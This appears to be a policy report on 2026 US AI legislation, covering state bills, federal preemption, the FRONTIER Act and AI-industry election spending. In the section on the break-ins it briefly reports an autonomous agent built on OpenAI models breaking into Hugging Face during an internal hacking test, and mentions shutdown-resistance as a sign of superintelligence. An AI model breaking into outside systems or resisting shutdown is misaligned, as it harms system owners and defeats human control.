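By the official record, the memo came a week after the House set the bill aside, so it can't explain why the House stopped. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo a few days before. But the pressure had started before the memo. On 15 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without offering any changes that would satisfy them. They probably began before or around the day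 the House set the bill aside.

The best evidence that the pressure worked is what House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters. He said he could understand the administration's concerns about states writing rules that touch on national security, and that the House would keep studying the bill (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). Schultz may have had doubts of his own, but a bill with unanimous committee support would normally have got a floor vote.

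Opposing the White House did not visibly hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though that doesn't mean they voted for him because of HB 286.

### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was mainly about discrimination by AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home or health care. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, run risk management programmes, assess the effects of their systems, and let people appeal decisions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators couldn't agree on changes in 2025, so they postponed the start date to 30 June 2026.

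Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, arguing the law was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked Colorado from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). The attorney general said he wouldn't enforce it while a replacement was pending. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect.

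The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it drops the risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments but still applies to AI used in a wide range of important decisions. It also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of AI.

The lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, since Polis had wanted changes from the day he signed the original. Technology companies had also warned that firms would avoid Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026). The suit probably changed each side's bargaining position. Until April, the strict law would have taken effect if the talks failed, which suited its supporters. After the judge blocked enforcement, failed talks would have left supporters with no working law, so a weaker one became their better option.

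### Connecticut tries again

Connecticut's 2025 AI bill, SB 2, passed the state Senate but collapsed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto because he thought it could hamper innovation. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains that the 2026 bill, SB 5, replaced a single framework for high-risk AI with several more specific rules. For example, employers will have to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions, and companies can't offer sexually explicit chatbots to minors. The bill also sets up an online AI academy. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out that the employment rules don't require risk assessments or mention "algorithmic discrimination".

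Connecticut's Senate passed SB 5 by 32 to 4 and its House by 131 to 17, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). On 6 May NetChoice (2026) asked Governor Lamont to veto the bill, arguing that it was redundant and unconstitutional and would worsen the patchwork of state laws. Lamont's office announced on 29 May that he had signed it.

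### What explains the different outcomes?

The table sets the five outcomes beside who fought each bill and what the governor did.

| State | Main opponents | Governor | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Trade groups and venture capital firms | Would sign only if legislators agreed to a rewrite | Signed, then cut back |
| Illinois | Trade groups, with OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Promised to sign | Passed with audits |
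| Utah | White House | Never received the bill | No House vote |
| Colorado | Technology companies, then xAI and the Justice Department in court | Signed the 2024 law but asked for changes | Replaced before taking effect |
| Connecticut | NetChoice | Threatened a veto in 2025, signed in 2026 | Passed as narrower rules |

Industry opposition alone explains little, because trade groups fought bills in New York, Illinois and Connecticut and lost the final decision in all three. They won concessions only where the governor also wanted changes. The governor's position therefore fits the outcomes best, but lobbying may have partly shaped it. Connecticut is the cleanest comparison because the same governor opposed one bill and signed another within about a year. He had long worried about how regulation would affect business, so the differences between the bills' texts probably mattered more than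 any change in the pressure on him. Newsom's two decisions in California follow the same pattern.

Having an existing law to copy helped both supporters and opponents of safety bills. In Illinois, sponsors used the California and New York laws as a starting point. In New York, Hochul used California's SB 53 to replace the RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed three months before SB 53 became law. Bores had hoped that other states would treat SB 53 as a minimum, but most of the final RAISE Act went no further than it. In Utah, copying California may have hurt the bill. Axios noted that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already criticised the California law for adding to the patchwork of state laws.

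The effect of White House pressure seems to have depended on party. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and she responded by saying that the federal government didn't care about protecting people from AI. A Democratic governor can win votes by saying that. Republican leaders in Utah had much more to lose by defying a Republican president, so a few phone calls and a one-sentence memo may have been enough to stop the bill there.

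## Why has Congress not passed an AI safety law?

Since 2025 the federal fight over AI has mostly been about preemption, or whether Congress should override state AI laws. Republican leaders and much of the industry want it to, while most Democrats, many state legislators of both parties and the main safety groups want to keep the state laws. In 2026 two members of the House proposed federal safety duties in return for limits on state ones. Their bill had not reached the House floor by early December, and its Democratic co-author is now changing the terms.

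### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Google and OpenAI supported blocking state laws, and Anthropic opposed it. The House passed the bill that month by 215 to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, which filled about two pages of a roughly thousand-page bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no.

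The budget bill was attractive because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But budget reconciliation covers only taxing and spending, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban on state AI laws into a funding condition. Under the Senate version, states that regulated AI would have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). This was much weaker than a ban, but it drew new objections. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk.

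One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that spared state laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and voices, provided those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. She then withdrew from the deal. MeriTalk quotes her saying that the new wording could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass federal protections, such as a children's online safety law, before blocking any state ones.

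Blackburn joined two Democrats and another Republican, Susan Collins, on an amendment to remove the state AI moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

The count exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Once the deal had collapsed, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep the provision. The narrow margin on the budget bill probably explains the provision's defeat better. The bill passed the Senate by 51 to 50 on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote, according to Inside Privacy, so Republican leaders could not have passed it if they had lost one more senator over AI.

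Google and OpenAI did not get what they wanted, which counts against the idea that AI companies can buy laws from Congress. But they were asking for a change to existing policy, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side defending existing policy has a large advantage. The companies have that advantage when they oppose federal safety duties, because they have no such duties unless Congress acts.

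### Orders and frameworks from the White House

Republicans tried again with the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2026 and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order told the attorney general to set up a team solely to fight state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). States whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would also lose access to some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Republican senators had objected to much the same threat five months earlier.

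The executive order can't cancel state statutes, so it works only through lawsuits and states' fear of losing grants. The clearest result so far is in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined xAI's suit and legislators then replaced the law, which the governor had already wanted to change. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation.

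On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the framework asked Congress to protect children, stop electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these requests would require frontier developers to test models or report incidents. A law based on the framework would have overridden state safety rules without replacing them with anything comparable.

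### A three-year freeze in exchange for federal rules

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious offer of a trade on 4 June 2026, when they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

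In return, frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months, or face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Those duties went further than any state's. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the transparency and audit rules would have expired after three years too, unless Congress renewed them.

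Trahan's office said the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft didn't distinguish this from preemption. Two business groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Unions and consumer groups opposed it, as did safety groups that liked the duties it contained. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said this didn't justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another safety group, had already started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state against preemption.

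Opposition inside Trahan's own party was just as damaging. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In a letter on 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to drop the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026), which made it hard to present the fight as Democrats against business. The legislators also argued that companies would use the clause in court against state laws it was never meant to cover.

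The size of the draft was also a problem. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held it up, so Obernolte and Trahan split it. Bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing on the safety bill in November and a vote on a recombined package in December.

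### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. It sorts developers into three tiers by size, and developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Developer | Size, measured over three years | Added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with over 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
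| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Pay a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate, at least every six months |

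Policy Gradients notes that a large developer's auditor would check only whether the company had followed its framework and would not look closely at the framework's merits. By contrast, if a very large developer's licensed reviewer concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the reviewer would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The bill also protects licensed reviewers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. This protection should persuade more firms to become reviewers, but it also removes one reason for them to assess models carefully.

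The strongest part of the bill is the emergency power, which lets the Secretary suspend a model without warning if the danger seems immediate. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has up to 30 days after that to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. Until it lapses or is replaced, no court can lift it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Wilfully breaking an order could mean ten years in prison.

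A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Safety advocates worry instead that the bill permits the Secretary to act but never requires it. The Secretary works for the president, and a president who sees regulation as a threat to the industry might never allow an order.

Section 9(b), the preemption clause, would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It is narrower than the June draft, which covered all regulation of model development for three years, but it has no end date. It is unclear whether a law already in force, such as SB 53, counts as "new". The sponsors evidently thought so, because a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws.

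The bill would leave states some authority. Its list of covered subjects doesn't include whistleblower protection, so California's version would probably survive. The bill also leaves in place laws that don't single out AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws protecting children. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue under the federal law.

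### The break-ins

On 21 July 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was taking part in an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. In a press release from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, used the incident to argue for the bill, saying this kind of event "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

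Most of the FRONTIER Act came from the June draft, so the break-in cannot be the reason the bill exists. But the bill would probably apply to a similar event, because it makes companies report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no exception for testing, and its emergency power covers models used only internally.

As written, the AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, the incident that drew attention to the bill. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could be penalized up to $20 million a day. But the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing",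 and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released.

Members of both parties have put forward other plans:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
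- Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring lists some of the signs of superintelligence in the bill, such as an ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.
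- Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write security standards for organisations that use AI agents.

Anthropic has also circulated its own draft. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and brief Congress on them.

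Members of Congress introduced many bills after the break-ins, but held no floor vote on frontier safety in the next four months. In 1962 Congress passed its drug law within three months of the thalidomide story. One difference is that nobody died at Hugging Face, and most voters had never heard of the company. Another is that in 1962 both chambers were already working on one drug bill, which members could strengthen. In July 2026 supporters of AI regulation had several competing bills, and the one most likely to pass contained a clause that many of them had spent June campaigning against. Members also faced an election in November.

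### Acting without a statute

In 2026 the government restricted some frontier models without a safety law. Early in June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

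Export controls let the department restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Congress designed them for goods and technology with military uses, and they contain no standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. Officials can therefore act within days, but companies can't know in advance what will trigger an order, and the public can't tell whether the government applies the same test to every company.

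The FRONTIER Act would have limited this by making its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable. Officials could still try to get around the clause by giving a different reason, such as espionage. The events of June also gave companies a reason to want a statute, since a law with hearings and time limits may be better for them than an unexplained order.

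On 29 September the White House offered another alternative to law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. The Associated Press notes that the accord does not rule out future regulation, but that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

All of those companies except xAI had also made the White House's 2023 commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did so in July and Nvidia in September. The 2023 commitments were to test models before release, protect model weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The 2026 accord puts more emphasis on audits.

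The more important difference is that President Biden followed the 2023 commitments with a binding order. The companies had said they intended their commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and in October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and has shown no sign of wanting to turn his own accord into binding rules.

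It is hard to say whether the accord slowed the FRONTIER Act. Less than two weeks before the signing, Obernolte could only hope for a hearing, so the accord had no scheduled vote to stop. But it let members who dislike regulation say that the companies had already agreed to audits. Many Democrats were unmoved.

### A ceiling or a floor

On 19 November, after an election that gave Democrats control of both chambers, Trahan published an outline that would change section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

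Trahan had good reasons within her party to change her position. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, had said he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules. He was drafting his own bill, which would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, will join the House in January. In June, Axios had predicted that a Democratic majority would probably prefer its own framework to Trahan's deal with a Republican.

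Supporters of a ceiling argue that state AI laws cost the federal government money, as well as making companies follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which don't concern frontier safety.

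There is a better argument for a single standard on catastrophic risk. A developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, and an engineered pathogen would spread across state borders. The federal government has intelligence agencies and a centre that already tests models, while few states have anyone who could judge a biological weapons test. Keith reports that even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was also stricter than the state laws on most points, including audits, fines and the theft of model weights. Had it become law, people in all fifty states would have had more protection than Californians have now, even with states barred from setting stricter rules.

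The strongest argument for state authority is that states can act faster than Congress. They had passed three frontier safety laws while Congress had passed none. Trahan's November version adds audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The previous version, introduced only four months earlier, lacked them. If Congress had passed it, states could not have filled the gap with their own audit or disclosure rules, and the new duties would have had to wait for Congress to amend the law. A federal ceiling also leaves most enforcement to whoever is president, though the attorneys general's right to sue would reduce that problem.

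A strict federal standard that states could not exceed would be worth accepting if Congress could be relied on to update it, but Congress's record on AI gives little reason to expect that. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggests that Congress could get most of the benefit of a single standard without barring stricter state laws, by matching the strongest state protections. States would then have little reason to add much, and courts could settle direct conflicts under ordinary preemption rules.

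### The votes in the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act and its rivals lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If all 56 Democrats in the Senate support a bill with a floor, it will need four Republicans to end debate. That seems achievable, since Hawley has already co-sponsored one bill for mandatory testing and another to make AI developers liable for hacking by their agents. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

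A veto would be much harder to overcome. Supporters would need 11 of the 44 Republican senators to reach 67 votes, as well as about 31 Republicans in the House. These members would have to vote against their own president on a subject he cares about. Trump has resisted almost anything that might hinder the AI industry, which he sees as vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market.

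The kind of preemption in the bill affects both totals. Trump's framework asked for a national standard, so he might sign a bill with a ceiling and modest duties. But if 15 Senate Democrats rejected a ceiling, the bill's sponsors would need 19 Republicans to end debate. A floor should keep the Democrats together, but it would deny the White House and the trade groups the main thing they want in return for new rules. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that Democrats match their proposals to the White House framework, but doubts they could do so and still satisfy their own voters.

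Sponsors could also attach safety rules to a bill that the president badly wants, such as the annual defence bill. Leaders of both parties in the House already support using this year's defence bill to restrict chip exports. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within days. But sponsors would have to get safety rules into the bill, and Republicans failed to get preemption into it in 2025 even though they controlled both chambers.

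House Democrats have not settled who would write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

State legislatures could change the terms of a federal deal while Congress debates it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, and Democrats have just won full control of six more state governments. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at a group that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that the state laws have increased the pressure on Congress to act. Each new state law gives companies more reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single national standard, but it also gives supporters of the state laws more to lose by agreeing to that standard.

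## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, one favouring light federal rules on AI and the other stricter ones. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.) Most of the winners they backed would probably have won anyway. In the most expensive contest, a Manhattan primary, the industry's main target lost to a man who had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the target also backed.

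### A model from the crypto industry

The pro-industry AI network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The Intercept (2026) names Fairshake's funders as Andreessen Horowitz and two crypto companies the firm has invested in, Coinbase and Ripple Labs. Fairshake has one affiliate for Republican races, Defend American Jobs, and one for Democratic races, Protect Progress.

A super PAC of this kind starts with a very large fund and spends it unevenly. It gives modest support to many candidates in both parties who are likely to win anyway and may remember the help, and it spends heavily against a few opponents. Its advertisements rarely mention the group's own issue, because they are meant only to beat the candidate, and other politicians can work out why that candidate was targeted. If the threat of such spending works, the fund also influences politicians it never spends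 money on, which makes its effect very hard to measure.

In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Brown lost, but he might have lost anyway, since Trump won Ohio easily that year. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts Fairshake's total for 2024 at about $200 million and credits the group with a law on stablecoins, crypto tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. In 2026 Protect Progress spent nearly $5 million to unseat Al Green, a long-serving Texas Democrat, in a primary, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026).

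The Senate tested the model on 15 September 2026, when it voted on whether to take up the Clarity Act. The bill would have given the crypto industry its first full set of federal rules and put most of it under the small Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It needed 60 votes and got 49, with 50 against, WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reported. No Democrat voted for it, and four Republicans voted against it.

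Many Democrats objected that the bill did too little to stop elected officials from profiting from crypto. Trump had disclosed that he and his family earned $1.4 billion from crypto ventures in the previous year. Community banks also opposed the bill because it would have let stablecoin companies pay interest and compete with them for deposits.

A version of the bill had already passed the House, and the Senate can vote again, so the vote doesn't show that the money was useless. But Fairshake had spent two election cycles courting Democrats, and no Senate Democrat voted for the bill, the industry's biggest request. Once the debate turned to the president's own income, Democrats probably had more to fear from their voters than from Fairshake. In November, Ohio voters returned Brown to the Senate. Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit.

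### The two AI networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). It has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and shares a strategist with Fairshake. In October 2026 it added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $80.8 million in donations to the network. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. These four people supplied more than nine-tenths of the money. The network itself announced a higher figure, $140 million "committed".

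Leading the Future wants a single national framework instead of differing state laws. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, told CNBC that the group doesn't oppose every state law and supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had cut back.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future (Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Public First has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and a Republican arm, Defending Our Values. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws, though Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override them.

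Public First is only partly Anthropic's network, though news reports usually describe it that way. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given nothing since February, but Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributed half of the $80 million to the company.

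Public First Action, the nonprofit, doesn't have to name its donors. It provided about $23 million of the roughly $29 million that the network's two party arms had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and its page on Defending Our Values. If the group kept to Anthropic's condition, most of its election money came from people the public can't identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the safety side for this. The condition also has less effect than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work frees other donors' money for elections. Several Anthropic employees gave to the super PACs openly, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

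Meta concentrated on state politics. A committee it funds spent over $1.2 million on Texas state primaries, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists another $45 million and $20 million in dormant Meta committees.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that supports regulation, started in June 2026 to oppose the industry's groups. It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic representative from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana. Both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

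### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler in a safe Manhattan seat. He proposed independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible kill switch. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target, and he remained the only candidate it opposed.

Bores was an outsider at the time, with a 10% chance of winning on the betting market Kalshi, compared with 61% for Micah Lasher. Lasher had worked for both Nadler and Hochul, who endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him.

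Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which was co-founded by Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers. The attacks brought Bores national news coverage and a great deal of money from the network's opponents. Polls in May had him within four points of Lasher, and some had him ahead. On 23 June Lasher won by about 39% to 34%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Jack Schlossberg came third with 11%.

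Accounts agree that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, but they put the spending for him at either $15 million or $19 million. The lower figure covers one committee, Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC, which had reported spending $15.03 million by December. The higher figure comes from a Transformer article published just after the vote, which added two other committees to an early count of just over $13 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC. You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million. DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers and people linked to the effective altruism movement, spent $2.5 million.

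With the later figure for Public First, spending in support of Bores comes to about $21 million. The whole AI fight therefore cost about $29 million, slightly more than the $27 million in most headlines. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million, but counts only the two main networks' combined spending for and against Bores.

The $8 million against Bores does not include Bloomberg's $10 million, which also worked against him. Adding it gives about $18 million against Bores and $21 million for him, which is close to even, before counting what the campaigns themselves spent. Without it, Bores appears to have lost despite having more than twice as much money behind him.

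Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the backlash against Leading the Future lifted Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is on Bores's side, but betting odds also suggest the backlash helped. They gave Bores a 31% chance on the day before the vote, three times his chance when the attacks began. The attacks may still have cost him the last few points he needed. Nobody can separate the two effects, because the attacks also brought him money and publicity.

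Leading the Future gained little in policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". However, Congress lost a potential member who understood the technology and would have made AI safety his main issue.

The warning to other politicians may have mattered more. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that such spending is partly a signal to them. The signal was mixed, because they also saw an obscure state legislator nearly win. The spending hurt the donors too. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again.

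### Why the win rates can't be compared

In November, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the outlet reported those figures. The table also shows spending.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
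| Reported spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

In the second row, the figure for Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed, and the figure for Public First comes from Transformer's tracker. The gap between the two spending rows probably consists of running costs, state races and issue advertising.

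Leading the Future's higher win rate mostly reflects which candidates it chose. If it backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 40% chance, it would expect about 41 winners even if its money made no difference. If Public First backed seven near-certain winners and ten candidates who each had a 35% chance, it would expect about ten. These odds are invented, but they reproduce both results without assuming that either network's money changed any outcome.

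Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates by early July, according to CNBC's count, so it picked about 20 of its 48 after that, when it was much easier to tell who would win. Public First's 17 probably include Bores, a long shot whom it supported early. Leading the Future's total does not include its campaign against him.

The third problem is that Democrats did extremely well everywhere. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). In one Florida district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had helped in his primary, beat Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First had supported with more than $850,000. That counts as a win for Leading the Future, the industry's network, but a Democratic incumbent didn't need much help that year. According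 to CBS News exit polls, the election was a referendum on Trump, and the cost of living was the main grievance.

Neither network spent much on general-election races that either party could have won. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to such races by 29 October, less than a week before the vote. The groups had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. The final share was probably higher, because Leading the Future's affiliates put $4.8 million into South Carolina's Senate race in the last weeks. Their candidate, the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

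Concentrating on primaries was reasonable in itself, because in a safe seat the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress, and few people vote in it, so advertising goes further. White's *Election results* counted crypto and AI money together in the primaries for 88 seats and found that the spending achieved its goal in 80, but that only 72% of the money went to the winning side. The groups did better in cheap contests than in expensive ones, partly because they were funding both sides in races like Bores's.

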